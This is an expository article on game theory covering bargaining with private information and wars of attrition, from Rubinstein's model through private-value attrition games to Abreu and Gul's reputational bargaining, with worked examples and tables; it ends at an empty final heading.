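# Gradual Disclosure of Private Information in Bargaining and Wars of Attrition

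## Private information and the ways it comes out

Bargaining under private information is a subject in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It deals with negotiations in which at least one side knows something relevant to the deal that the other doesn't, such as the lowest price a seller would take or how many weeks a union's members can go without pay. A war of attrition is a related contest in which waiting hurts both sides and whoever holds out longest wins the prize. In both, the private information often comes out slowly, through refusals and silence, and sometimes it never comes out.

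### Why delay is a puzzle

The usual starting point is a model that Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, in which neither player has private information. Two players divide a cake of size 1. Player 1 proposes a split, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 refuses, one period passes and player 2 makes the next proposal. They alternate in this way until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. A share that arrives one period late is worth only a fraction of the same share today. This fraction is the player's discount factor, $\delta_1$ for player 1 and $\delta_2$ for player 2, and it is close to 1 for a patient player.

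Let $x$ be the share player 1 gets when proposing and $y$ the share player 2 gets when proposing. Player 2 can always refuse and collect $y$ next period, which is worth $\delta_2 y$ now, so player 1 has to offer that much and keeps $x = 1 - \delta_2 y$. The same reasoning with the roles switched gives $y = 1 - \delta_1 x$. Solving the two equations yields player 1's share:

$$x = \frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}$$

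Player 2 gets the remainder and accepts at once. If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets about 53% of the cake. If player 2 is less patient, with a discount factor of 0.8, player 1's share rises to about 71%. Ray shows in *Binding Agreements I* (2006) that this is the only outcome in which each player's strategy remains a best reply after every history. Without that requirement, any split could be an equilibrium, because a player could threaten to refuse anything below, say, 0.6. That threat is not credible, because with a discount factor of 0.9, getting 0.6 tomorrow is worth 0.54 today, so a player offered 0.55 would take it.

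Neither player waits in this game because neither would gain by it. Player 1 knows what waiting is worth to player 2 and offers exactly that, so player 2 gains nothing by refusing. If player 1 demanded more, player 2 would refuse, and the cake would be worth less to both of them by the next round. This depends on player 1 knowing $\delta_2$. If player 1 had to guess, the offer might be too low, and player 1 would then learn something about $\delta_2$ from the refusal.

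Real bargainers do wait. In the United States, 30 strikes and lockouts of at least 1,000 workers began in 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *30 major work stoppages began in 2025 and idled 306,800 workers*, 2026). *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* (Fong and Waisman, 2025) found that on eBay, where an offer stays open for 48 hours, buyers took 6.1 hours on average to make a counteroffer and sellers took 5.4. Some of that is surely people being away from their screens, and Fong and Waisman say their data cannot settle whether the delay is deliberate. The outcomes of negotiations are stronger evidence that bargainers often fail to agree at once. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* (Backus, Blake, Larsen and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 25 million eBay listings and found that a third of the negotiations ended in immediate agreement, as Rubinstein's model predicts, while most ended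 in a late agreement or none.

The standard explanation for delay is private information. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, note that both sides of a strike or lawsuit would do better to settle at the start on the terms they eventually reach. But they have to learn about each other to find those terms, and each has a reason to mislead the other. However, a strike doesn't by itself prove that either side had private information, because there are rival explanations. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, obtained delay without private information by letting the players also choose how to treat each other while they disagree.

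### Why the two sides do not just tell each other

Suppose a seller and a buyer each know only what the good is worth to themselves, the two values are independent, and neither side can be sure in advance that there is a gain from trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that under these conditions no voluntary, unsubsidised procedure, however well designed, produces a trade in every case where one is worthwhile.

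Ausubel and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Each side writes down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade halfway between the two. In the best equilibrium, a seller with value $s$ asks for $2s/3 + 1/4$ and a buyer with value $b$ bids $2b/3 + 1/12$. If the seller values the good at 0.3 and the buyer values it at 0.5, the seller asks for 0.45 and the buyer bids about 0.42, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a gain of 0.2. In general, the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter. This equilibrium captures 84% of the possible gains, and no other procedure does better on average.

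Anyone who knows the two formulas can work back from the prices to the values. In 7 out of 32 cases, the buyer and seller fail to trade and then both learn that a deal would have helped them, but under the rules they must walk away. Outside a model they would probably keep talking, and if they had expected to, they would have written down different prices. That is one reason economists moved on to models in which bargaining takes time.

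The theorem covers only hidden *values*, a limit that matters for wars of attrition. If the two sides know each other's values but not how costly each finds delay, an immediate deal at some price between the two values wastes nothing. Uncertainty about the cost of delay can still lead to delay, but only because of how the game is set up.

### Types, beliefs and equilibrium

A player's type is whatever that player privately knows about itself, such as its value for the prize or its cost of waiting. A player's belief is the probability it assigns to each possible type of the other player. In continuous time, economists usually describe impatience by a discount rate $r$, the rate at which a payoff loses value as it is postponed. With periods of length $\Delta$, the discount factor is $\delta = e^{-r\Delta}$, which is close to 1 when periods are very short, even for an impatient player.

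The standard solution for games of this kind is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It specifies a strategy for every type of every player and a belief at every point where a player must move. Each strategy must be a best reply from every such point onward, given the beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Strategies and beliefs therefore depend on each other. For example, a seller interprets a refusal based on which buyers the seller expects to refuse, and buyers take that interpretation into account when deciding whether to refuse.

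Bayes' rule can't determine beliefs after a move that no type was supposed to make, because applying it would mean dividing by zero, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't restrict beliefs there. This matters in bargaining because, as Ausubel and colleagues explain, a seller may take an unexpected offer as a sign that the buyer is eager and insist on worse terms. Fear of this response can keep the buyer from ever making the offer. Very different outcomes can therefore be equilibria. Pei (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining I*, criticizes the models of the 1980s for either making no robust prediction or getting one by adding restrictions on beliefs, on strategies or on who may make offers and when.

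### Learning from silence

Suppose an opponent is either strong, in which case it never concedes, or weak, in which case it concedes half the time in each round. The initial belief that it is strong is 20%. Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{strong}\mid\text{silence})}{P(\text{weak}\mid\text{silence})} = \frac{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{strong})}{P(\text{silence}\mid\text{weak})}\times\frac{P(\text{strong})}{P(\text{weak})}$$

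A strong opponent stays silent with probability 1 and a weak one with probability 1/2, so each silent round doubles the odds.

| Silent rounds so far | Odds, strong to weak | Belief that the opponent is strong | Chance of a concession next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% | 40% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 17% |

The last column falls because the opponents who are still silent are increasingly likely to be strong, even though a weak opponent remains just as likely to concede in each round. How quickly this happens depends on how often the observer thinks weak opponents concede. If that were only one time in ten, three silent rounds would raise the belief that the opponent is strong from 20% to only about 26%.

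### Why beliefs cannot drift

The belief in the table rises with waiting only if no concession comes, and its average across all outcomes stays the same. The first round has a 60% chance of passing without a concession, which raises the belief to 33%, and a 40% chance of a concession, which lowers it to zero. The average is $0.6 \times 1/3 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.2$, which equals the starting belief. After three rounds the belief is 67% with probability 0.3 and zero with probability 0.7, so the average is again 0.2.

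Whatever the evidence, the average belief after a round equals the belief before it, and mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The proof is that the probability that the opponent is strong equals the probability that it is strong and silent plus the probability that it is strong and concedes, and the average belief after the round is that same sum. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, gives the intuition that people who expect to change their minds in a particular direction should have done so already.

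Disclosure can spread beliefs out. One common measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the belief. It starts at 0.16 in the example and falls to 0.067 on average after three rounds. The drop of 0.093 is exactly the variance of the belief at that point, so beliefs move as much, on average, as uncertainty falls. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) describes a statistical test based on this equality. If people's beliefs move more, on average, than their uncertainty falls, they are not following Bayes' rule.

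The opponent can still gain by spreading out the observer's beliefs. Suppose the observer gives in once the belief that the opponent is strong reaches 50%. No disclosure can bring the observer to that point more than 40% of the time, because beliefs must average 20%, and 40% of 50% is already 20%. Two rounds of the example reach this limit, leaving the belief at 50% with probability 0.4 and at zero otherwise. Liang also proves the converse, that for any spread of beliefs with the right average, some signal produces it. The averaging rule is therefore the only limit that probability theory imposes, and any others come from what the players are willing to do.

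The rule describes the forecast of someone who does not know the truth, but the opponent knows it and so has a different forecast. Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, show that the belief in the true type rises on average with each new observation. In the example, a strong opponent knows the belief will rise from 20% to 33% in the first round, while a weak one expects it to fall to about 17%. With three or more types, the belief in a false type can also rise on average for a while. Suppose we add a middling type that concedes one time in ten, and start with 20% strong, 20% middling and 60% weak. The middling type expects the belief that it is strong to rise to about 26% after one round, because it behaves more like the strong type than the weak type does.

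### Waiting, offers, proof and talk

In the example, the only evidence was time. Waiting is informative whenever some types lose more by it than others. Offers and refusals can also reveal information. A buyer who values a house highly loses more by delaying the purchase, so if any buyer accepts a given price, all buyers with higher values accept it too. Ausubel and colleagues use this to show that the seller learns from a refusal that the buyer's value lies below some cutoff. The cutoff can be well above the refused price, since a buyer may refuse a price below their value in the hope of a lower one.

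A player may also be able to prove its type, with audited accounts for instance, or may just make claims that don't directly affect its payoff and that nobody can check. Players can often reveal information in several ways at once. Backus and Tadelis (2020), in *Empirical Analysis of Bargaining*, describe eBay negotiations in which each side may make up to three offers, take up to two days over each reply and attach a message of up to 250 characters. A seller who gets a low bid after a day and a half, with a note about a tight budget, can weigh the price, the delay and the note, but the note is the easiest to fake.

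### Separating, pooling and partial revelation

How much any of these channels reveals depends on whether different types behave differently. Behaviour is separating if each type does something that no other type does. If every weak opponent conceded in the first round, a single silent round would raise the belief from 20% to 100%. Behaviour is pooling if all types do the same thing. If no weak opponent ever conceded, the belief would stay at 20% however long the silence lasted. Revelation is partial if an act is more likely from some types than from others but does not identify the type. This happens when weak opponents concede half the time. It also happens with the refused price, where no type has to randomise because everyone below the cutoff refuses and everyone above it accepts.

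When players show strength by waiting, it is usually unstable for all weak players to concede at once or for none to concede at all. If they all conceded at once, silence would be perfect proof of strength, so a weak player could pass as strong by keeping quiet for one round. This would be worth doing unless the losses from that round were very large. If no weak player ever conceded, silence would prove nothing, and each would bear the losses from waiting for little gain. A weak player will concede sometimes and hold out at other times only if both are equally good for it. The belief that a silent player is strong then rises step by step for as long as the silence lasts.

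## Outlasting an opponent whose stakes are unknown

In a war of attrition nobody makes offers, so each player decides only when to give up. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to study conflicts between animals. Bishop and Cannings generalised it in 1978, and in the same year they and Maynard Smith extended it to cases where each animal knows only its own value for the prize. Economists have since applied the model to strikes, rival technical standards and firms that each hope the other will leave a shrinking market.

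### When both sides know the stakes

Suppose first that each player knows how much the other values the prize, and that each loses 1 per unit of time while they fight. In one kind of equilibrium, player 1 plans never to quit, so player 2 quits at once. Player 1 loses nothing by planning this, because player 1 never has to carry it out.

There are also equilibria with real fighting. In these both players randomise, so quitting now and waiting a little longer must be equally good for each. Let $v$ be a player's value for the prize and $\lambda$ the hazard rate at which the opponent concedes. Waiting for a short time $dt$ costs $dt$ and wins the prize with probability $\lambda\,dt$, so the two options are equally good when

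$$v\lambda = 1, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{v}$$

Nothing in this condition changes with time, so the hazard rate is constant. An opponent who has held out for ten hours is exactly as likely to quit in the next minute as one who has just arrived, and the players learn nothing from silence.

The hazard rate at which a player concedes depends on the other player's value. Levin (2004), in *Wars of Attrition*, gives an example in which the two players value the prize at 5 and 10. To keep the first player indifferent, the second must concede at rate 1/5, while the first concedes at only 1/10. The player who values the prize less therefore wins two times out of three. The contest lasts 3.3 units of time on average, and each player's expected winnings are also 3.3 (two thirds of 5, or one third of 10), so the expected losses from fighting cancel the expected winnings.

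Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, worked out every equilibrium of this game. At most one player can have a positive chance of conceding at the start, because if both did, each would rather wait an instant to see whether the other concedes. This chance can take many values, so there is often a continuum of equilibria with fighting, as well as equilibria in which one side gives up immediately.

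### When each side knows only its own value

Now suppose each player's value is private and independent of the other's. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a player's value is $v$ or less, and let $f(v)$ be the density, or how common values near $v$ are. The lowest possible value is 0. A player with a higher value has more to gain from holding on, so we look for an equilibrium in which both players follow the same rule, quitting at a time $t(v)$ that rises with $v$.

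Consider a player with value $v$ whose time to quit has come. The opponent is still there and follows the same rule, so the opponent's value must be at least $v$. During the next short interval $dt$, the opponents who quit are those with values between $v$ and $v + dv$, where $dv = dt/t'(v)$. They make up a share $f(v)\,dv/(1-F(v))$ of the opponents who could still be there. Waiting through the interval brings in $v$ times that share and costs $dt$. Setting the two equal gives

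$$t'(v) = \frac{v f(v)}{1-F(v)}$$

A player with value 0 can gain nothing by fighting and quits at once, so $t(0) = 0$. If values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then $f(v) = 1$ and $1 - F(v) = 1 - v$, and integrating gives the formula that Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, report for this case:

$$t(v) = -v - \ln(1-v)$$

A player with value 0.5 quits at about time 0.19, and one with value 0.9 at about 1.40. The second player waits about seven times as long, even though their value is less than twice as high. Near the top of the range, few possible opponents are left, so each small step up in value rules out a large share of them. If that step took little time, waiting slightly longer would give a player such a good chance of winning that nobody would quit.

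No player gains by breaking the rule. At time 0.19, for example, the opponent concedes at a hazard rate of 2, so a player with value 0.5 expects to gain 1 per unit of time by waiting, which equals the cost of waiting. A player with value 0.9 expects to gain 1.8 and should stay. A player with value 0.3 would expect to gain only 0.6 and should already have left.

Private values remove two of the odd features of the known-values game. The prize always goes to the player who values it more, and players expect a net gain from fighting. A player with value $v$ expects to gain $v^2/2$, which is 0.125 for a value of 0.5. Levin shows that players' expected losses from fighting equal their expected payments in an auction where the highest bidder wins at the second-highest bid. Their combined losses therefore average 1/3, the expected value of the lower of their two valuations. The prize is worth 2/3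 to the winner on average, so fighting still wastes half of its value.

### What continued fighting reveals

| Time | Lowest value still in the contest | Average value of a remaining opponent | Opponent's hazard rate | Chance that the contest lasts this long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 4 | 56% |
| 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 25% |
| 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.33 | 6% |
| 1.40 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.11 | 1% |

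Players drop out continuously, starting with those who have the lowest values, so the longer a player stays, the higher the minimum value they reveal, even though nobody speaks. A player with value 0.3 could easily claim to have a high value, but only a player with a value of at least 0.9 finds it worth waiting until time 1.40.

Learning slows over time. Ruling out the lower half of the values takes 0.19 units of time, and ruling out the next quarter takes another 0.44. The hazard rate of concession also falls, because the remaining opponents are harder to outlast. A player with value 0.9 who has reached time 0.64 should still expect a concession fairly soon, but not as soon as at the start.

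When the contest ends, the loser's quitting time reveals the loser's exact value, but shows only that the winner's value is at least as high. Keeping the exact value private doesn't hurt the winner, and might help if the two deal with each other repeatedly.

### Whether private information causes the delay

Delay doesn't require private information, since it also occurs when the players know each other's values. More uncertainty can also shorten the contest. The players' combined spending equals the lower of their two values on average, so the average contest lasts half that long. If each side knows only that the other's value is very close to 10, the contest lasts about 5 units of time on average, the same as when both know the values are exactly 10. If the values may lie anywhere between 0 and 20, it lasts only 3.3 on average.

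Private values give each player a reason to quit at one time rather than another. When values are known, each player has to randomise at the rate that keeps the *opponent* indifferent, although any other rate would serve the player equally well. When values are private, nobody randomises, and a player's quitting time looks random to the opponent only because the opponent doesn't know the player's value.

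Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2022), in *The absence of attrition in a war of attrition under complete information*, argue that the randomised equilibria are fragile. They keep everything public but let the payoffs during the contest fluctuate, as profits do, and give the two players different exit payoffs. They find no randomised equilibrium in strategies that depend only on current conditions, however small the fluctuations or the difference between the players. Roughly, two firms that randomise would have to do so over the same range of market conditions, since neither will bear losses unless the other might leave. The top of that range has to be the point at which each firm would leave if its rival were certain to stay forever, but this point differs between firms with different exit payoffs.

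Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2022), in *Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in the War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, call the conclusion that no attrition can take place "unwarranted", because that conclusion relies on firms spreading their randomisation smoothly over a range. They also allow a firm to randomise at a single point, leaving with some probability each time the market falls to that level. In their example, two firms would get different amounts from selling their assets. The firm that would get less randomises at the level where it would leave if its rival never did. Its rival leaves for certain at a lower level, which must be just low enough to make the first firm indifferent between staying and leaving. Between these levels, both firms stay and lose money.

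Delay without private information is possible even when payoffs fluctuate and the players differ, but only if they randomise in a very particular way. Décamps and colleagues suggest how to look for this in data. While both firms remain, their market values should move in opposite directions, because bad news that brings one firm closer to leaving is good news for the other.

Private information can also concern what a player has done rather than how much it values the prize. In *Costly Bargaining as a War of Attrition* (Karagözoğlu and Rachmilevitch, 2018), two players divide a pie, and in each period each secretly decides whether to pay a small fee to remain in the next one. If they fail to agree and only one has paid, that player takes the whole pie. With a fee of 1% of the pie and a discount factor of 0.99, there is an equilibrium in which each player pays with a probability of about 98%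 and demands the whole pie. Each player's expected payoff is only about 1% of the pie. If the players can see each other's payments, the only symmetric equilibrium is efficient. Everyone's values and costs are public in both versions, so the difference comes entirely from hiding the payments.

### Equilibria in which one side is more aggressive

In the private-values equilibrium above, both players use the same strategy. Nalebuff and Riley proved that there is also a continuum of equilibria in which the players use different strategies, even if both values come from the same distribution. A visible difference between the players, such as age, is enough to let them coordinate on who will be the aggressive one.

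Let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the values of the player 1 and the player 2 who would quit at a given moment. When values are uniform between 0 and 1, every equilibrium with gradual concession on both sides satisfies

$$\frac{y_1}{1-y_1} = k\,\frac{y_2}{1-y_2}$$

for some positive constant $k$. The symmetric equilibrium has $k = 1$. If $k = 9$, a player 1 with value 0.9 quits at the same moment as a player 2 with value 0.5, at about 0.49. The first has given up far sooner than the 1.40 of the symmetric equilibrium, and the second has held on well past 0.19. Player 2 wins about 82% of the contests, although neither side values the prize more on average.

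Each player's behaviour is a best response to the other's. Player 2 finds it worth waiting even with a modest value because player 1 concedes quickly, while player 1 needs a high value to wait because player 2 concedes slowly. Nalebuff and Riley suggest that such equilibria could explain pecking orders within a species. The order would not be absolute, since a low-ranking animal would mount a serious challenge when it valued the prize highly enough.

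Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero (2026), in *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, classify the equilibria with a single function, which they call the hazard potential:

$$\Lambda(v) = \int \frac{f(x)}{x\,(1-F(x))}\,dx$$

In any equilibrium, the difference $\Lambda(y_1) - \Lambda(y_2)$ stays constant while both sides are conceding. For uniform values, $\Lambda(v) = \ln\frac{v}{1-v}$, which gives the equation above.

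What is left undetermined depends on how $\Lambda$ behaves near the lowest possible value. If $\Lambda$ falls without limit there, as it does for uniformly distributed values, both sides start conceding from the lowest value upward whatever the constant is, and the only thing left open is how aggressive one side is relative to the other. In a simple case, where values are exponentially distributed with mean 1, one side quits at $\gamma v^2/2$ and the other at $v^2/(2\gamma)$, for any positive $\gamma$.

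If $\Lambda$ instead has a finite floor, a nonzero constant means that when the lowest-value player on one side is about to quit, the other side's marginal value is already higher. Everyone on that other side with a lower value must have quit at time zero, and the equilibria differ in how many do so. Suppose the lowest value is 1 and the chance of a value above $x$ is $1/x$, a form of the Pareto distribution. In one equilibrium, every player 1 with a value below 2 concedes immediately, and every player 2 with a value above 2 fights forever. Each group makes up half of its side. A model with this many equilibria can't predict who will win, or whether there will be a fight, without further argument.

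### A small chance that a player never quits

The usual further argument is that some players might never quit. Nalebuff and Riley imagine an animal that has a small probability of becoming enraged and fighting to the death. Suppose 1% of animals become enraged and the others' values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. All the ordinary animals then quit within a finite time, and the latest quitting time must be the same on both sides. If all the ordinary animals on side 1 quit earlier, any ordinary animal still fighting on side 2 would know that its opponent was enraged and would quit at once. Only the symmetric equilibrium satisfies this condition.

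The enraged animals hardly change how other animals behave in this equilibrium. An animal with value 0.5 quits at time 0.190, compared with 0.193 without them, and one with the highest possible value quits at about 3.65 instead of never. They mainly rule out the equilibria in which an animal with a modest value can credibly threaten to fight for a very long time.

Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero prove that this device is mathematically equivalent to one in which winners pay partly according to how long they had planned to fight, so that planning to fight forever is no longer free. They trace this second device to Amann and Leininger's *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions* (1996). They state in their abstract that either device picks out a single equilibrium only if values have an upper limit, but they correct this in a note to their proof. The argument works for every distribution they consider,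 with or without an upper limit.

The same device settles the known-values game. Suppose the players with values 5 and 10 each have a 1% chance of being unable to quit. At the hazard rates found earlier, the player with value 10 would take about 23 units of time to reach the point where it would still be in the game only if it were unable to quit, and the player with value 5 would take 46. Both have to reach that point at the same time, so the player with value 5 must be likely to concede at the start. Levin's formula puts the chance that it concedes immediately at 90%, so the player who values the prize more now usually wins, as one would expect.

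Never quitting can be rational. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) study two competing firms that each know their own costs but not their rival's. The longer both firms stay, the more pessimistic each becomes, because a rival that hasn't left probably has low costs. The model has a unique equilibrium because, with some probability, a firm's costs are so low that it would stay forever even if its rival did too. Whether that assumption is plausible depends on the industry, since no firm would stay forever in a market that is dying altogether.

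Bargaining can also produce such players. Ponsati and Sakovics (1995), in *The War of Attrition with Incomplete Information*, characterise the equilibria when both sides have private information and discount the future. In their model, only two agreements are possible, and each side prefers a different one. Suppose a player gets 70% of a surplus under one agreement and 30% under the other, and has a private alternative worth some share of the surplus. If the alternative is worth 10%, the player gains 20% by yielding and 60% by winning. At a discount rate of 10% a month, postponing the smaller gain costs 2% of the surplus a month, so the player will wait only if the opponent's hazard rate is at least 5% a month. If the alternative is worth 25%, a hazard rate of 1.25% is enough. If it is worth more than 30%, the player never yields, because yielding would be worse than no deal. Obstinate types,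 who refuse to yield whatever their interests, play a similar role in reputation models of bargaining.

Jarque, Ponsatí and Sákovics explain in *Mediation* why bargainers might end up with only two possible agreements even if they could compromise. A player who offers a partial concession gives up some of the surplus and also reveals weakness, which may encourage the other side to hold out for more. If a mediator keeps partial offers secret until they are compatible, the players can agree on intermediate terms in equilibrium. When both sides' alternatives are uniformly distributed, the equilibrium with no compromises is the least efficient. Among the other equilibria, efficiency falls as the players use more of the possible compromises, so a mediator who allows every possible compromise may do worse than one who allows a few.

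### Being thought the weaker side

The selection argument makes it harder to explain delay as a war of attrition. *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) applies the argument to players whose values come from different distributions. As the chance that a player will never quit shrinks to zero, the player whom others perceive as weaker almost always gives up at the start, even if that player's actual value is higher.

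For example, suppose player 1's value is uniform between 0 and 1, player 2's is uniform between 0 and 2, and each again has a 1% chance of being unable to quit. In the unique equilibrium, half of the ordinary player 1s have quit by time 0.004, compared with 0.19 when both values lie between 0 and 1. By time 0.004, the only ordinary player 2s to have quit are those with values below about 0.02. A player 1 who values the prize at 0.5 would surrender almost immediately to a player 2 who values it at 0.03, because player 1 can't tell that this opponent is weak.

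Myatt concludes that the war of attrition cannot explain delay by itself. This conclusion seems too strong for many practical cases. By Myatt's own calculations, a player quits immediately only if the chance that a player will never quit is very small, and players who look nearly alike still fight. But the result undermines the common practice of analysing two identical players and assuming that a small difference between them would change little.

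In *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, Myatt (2025) obtains a unique equilibrium by imposing a distant deadline. He finds that a player's strength depends on how likely others think it is to have a very high value (the upper tail of their beliefs), rather than on the average value they expect. Greater uncertainty about a player therefore tends to make that player stronger, which gives even a player with an ordinary value a reason to keep others uncertain.

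In all of these models, both sides have private information. *A Sequential Concession Game with Asymmetric Information* (Ordover and Rubinstein, 1986) considers a dispute that will end on a fixed date if neither side concedes first, and in which only one side knows how it would end. An example is a lawsuit in which only the defendant knows what the evidence will show. No compromise is possible. In equilibrium, the informed player concedes at the start with a large probability. If it doesn't, each player concedes at a rate that keeps the other indifferent between conceding now and waiting another round. Much of the information is therefore revealed in the first round, and the rest comes out gradually.

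### Contests with more than two players

When more than two players compete, those who remain can learn a good deal about each other from the early departures. Levin analyses contests in which several players want a limited number of prizes and those who have dropped out bear little or no further cost. As that further cost approaches zero, players leave in quick succession, lowest values first, until there is just one more player than there are prizes, and the prolonged fight is among those who are left. If three players with values between 0 and 1 compete for one prize, the one with the lowest value leaves almost at once and the other two fight for 0.25 units of time on average, compared with 0.17 if only two players had entered. The third player bears almost no cost but still makes the contest longer, because the two who remain are those with the highest values.

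High values have the opposite effect when the prize is a public good that any one player can provide for everyone. Conceding then means paying for the good, and the players who value it most lose the most by waiting. Li (2026), in *Multiple-Player War of Attrition with Asymmetric Private Values*, shows that these players provide it earlier. A player also provides it earlier if the others believe that player is likely to have a high value. The others then wait longer, so the player has less reason to wait for them. Some players in Li's model value the good at less than its cost and so never provide it, and their presence again makes the equilibrium essentially unique.

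Delay in Li's model doesn't disappear as the group grows. If everyone has the same cost of providing the good and the same discount rate, the share of the good's value lost to waiting approaches that cost divided by the highest value anyone might have. For example, if providing the good costs 1 and the highest possible value is 4, a large group loses about a quarter of the value to waiting.

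## Pretending to be unable to yield

In the war of attrition, a small chance that a player can never quit mainly selected one equilibrium from many. In bargaining, it also gives players who can yield a reason to imitate those who can't. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, built the standard model of this behaviour. Two players divide a pie of size 1. An obstinate player always demands the same share, accepts that share or more and refuses anything less. A flexible player wants the best deal available and loses by waiting. Both players know the size of the pie and both discount rates, and are unsure only whether the other is obstinate. A player's reputation is the probability the opponent assigns to that player being obstinate.

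The starting reputations can be small, say one in a hundred. They matter because a player's reputation grows for as long as the player holds out.

### Why a compromise amounts to surrender

Suppose both players have demanded 60% and player 1 then offers to settle for half. No obstinate player would do that, so the offer proves that player 1 is flexible, while player 2 might still be obstinate. Extending an argument from Roger Myerson's 1991 game theory textbook, Abreu and Gul show that player 1 now ends up with about 40%, the share player 1 would have received by accepting player 2's demand.

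The argument works backwards in time. Player 1 has a reason to hold out only if player 2 may be flexible and may soon concede. Each refusal by player 2 makes that less likely, so player 1 would give up by some final date. A flexible player 2 who is close to that date will wait for it. Player 1 therefore gains nothing by holding out through that last period and should give up before it begins, which makes the final date earlier. When offers can follow each other quickly, repeating this reasoning moves the date back to the moment player 1 showed flexibility.

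A flexible player gains no more by softening a demand than by accepting the opponent's, so in effect the player can only insist or accept. Bargaining therefore becomes a war of attrition, even though the rules allow any offer. Ponsati and Sakovics, among others, assumed this structure in earlier concession models.

Abreu and Gul also prove that the outcome of their reputational model doesn't depend on who makes offers when, as long as both players can make them often. It does in Rubinstein's model. If two equally patient players reply within seconds, but the pause after player 1's refusals is twice as long as the pause after player 2's, player 1 gets only a third of the pie. It seems unlikely that a second or two would matter so much in a real negotiation. Abreu and Gul's result does require that obstinate players accept nothing less than they demand. If some of them demanded 60% but would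 take 48%, the order of offers could matter again.

### How fast each side gives in

Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the shares demanded, which add up to more than 1, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the discount rates. A flexible player 1 who accepts now gets $1-a_2$. Waiting for a short time $dt$ costs $r_1(1-a_2)\,dt$. If player 2 concedes in that time, player 1 gets $a_1$ instead, which is better by $a_1+a_2-1$. Player 1 is indifferent between accepting and waiting if player 2 concedes at a hazard rate of $r_1(1-a_2)/(a_1+a_2-1)$. Written for either player $i$ facing an opponent $j$, the rate is

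$$\lambda_i = \frac{r_j(1-a_i)}{a_i+a_j-1}$$

This is the rate as the opponent sees it, without knowing whether the player is flexible. It stays constant, although only flexible players ever concede and they make up a shrinking share of those who are still holding out. A player who is still flexible must therefore become more and more likely to give in. If player $i$ starts with reputation $z_i$ and doesn't concede at the outset, the reputation after time $t$ is $z_i e^{\lambda_i t}$. It reaches certainty at

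$$T_i = \frac{-\ln z_i}{\lambda_i}$$

By then every flexible player $i$ would have conceded.

### Why both reputations must reach certainty together

If player 1's reputation reached certainty first, say at noon, a flexible player 2 would concede then, knowing that player 1 would never yield. A flexible player 1 who was about to concede at one minute to noon would foresee this and wait, since it would lose almost nothing by waiting and gain a sizeable chance of winning. Player 1 would therefore never concede just before noon, which contradicts the constant rate of concession. The same argument rules out player 2's reputation reaching certainty first.

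Without a concession at time zero, $T_1$ and $T_2$ will usually differ, but they must be equal in equilibrium. Neither side can have a positive probability of conceding at any single later moment, since the opponent would stop conceding just beforehand in anticipation. Such a concession is possible at time zero because there is no earlier moment at which the opponent could stop. The side with the larger $T_i$, whose reputation would take longer to build, must concede at time zero with just enough probability that, if it *doesn't*, its reputation jumps to the level needed to finish building at the same time as its opponent's. As in the ordinary war of attrition, only one side can have a positive probability of conceding at time zero, so these conditions leave a single equilibrium.

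### An example

Suppose both players demand 0.6 and have a discount rate of 0.1, and player 1 is obstinate with probability 0.1 and player 2 with probability 0.01. Each concedes at a rate of $0.1 \times 0.4/0.2 = 0.2$. Player 1's reputation for obstinacy would take 11.5 units of time to reach certainty, and player 2's would take 23.0. Player 2 is therefore weaker and has to concede at once with probability $1 - 0.01/0.1 = 0.9$. If player 2 doesn't concede at once, its reputation jumps from 1% to 10%.

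| Time | Reputation of both players | Rate at which a player who is still flexible concedes | Chance that the contest lasts this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 | 10% | 0.22 | 10% |
| 3.5 | 20% | 0.25 | 2.5% |
| 6.9 | 40% | 0.33 | 0.6% |
| 10.4 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.2% |
| 11.5 | 100% | none left | 0.1% |

A flexible player 1 expects $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$, and a flexible player 2 expects 0.40. In one case out of a thousand both players are obstinate and they never agree.

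Now suppose that player 1, too, is obstinate with a probability of only 0.01. The players are evenly matched, so neither concedes at the start and the contest can last up to 23.0 units of time. Each is willing to accept the other's demand immediately, so each expects 0.40, and a fifth of the pie is lost to delay. Player 2 expects the same amount in both cases, so the 0.18 that player 1 gains from a stronger reputation comes entirely from reducing the delay.

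In the evenly matched case, the loss is $2a-1$, where $a$ is the share each side demands. Discount rates don't affect it, because more impatient players also concede faster. If both sides demanded 0.9, each would concede at a rate of only 0.0125, the contest would last about 40 units of time on average instead of 2.5, and they would lose 80% of the pie.

### Patience and greed

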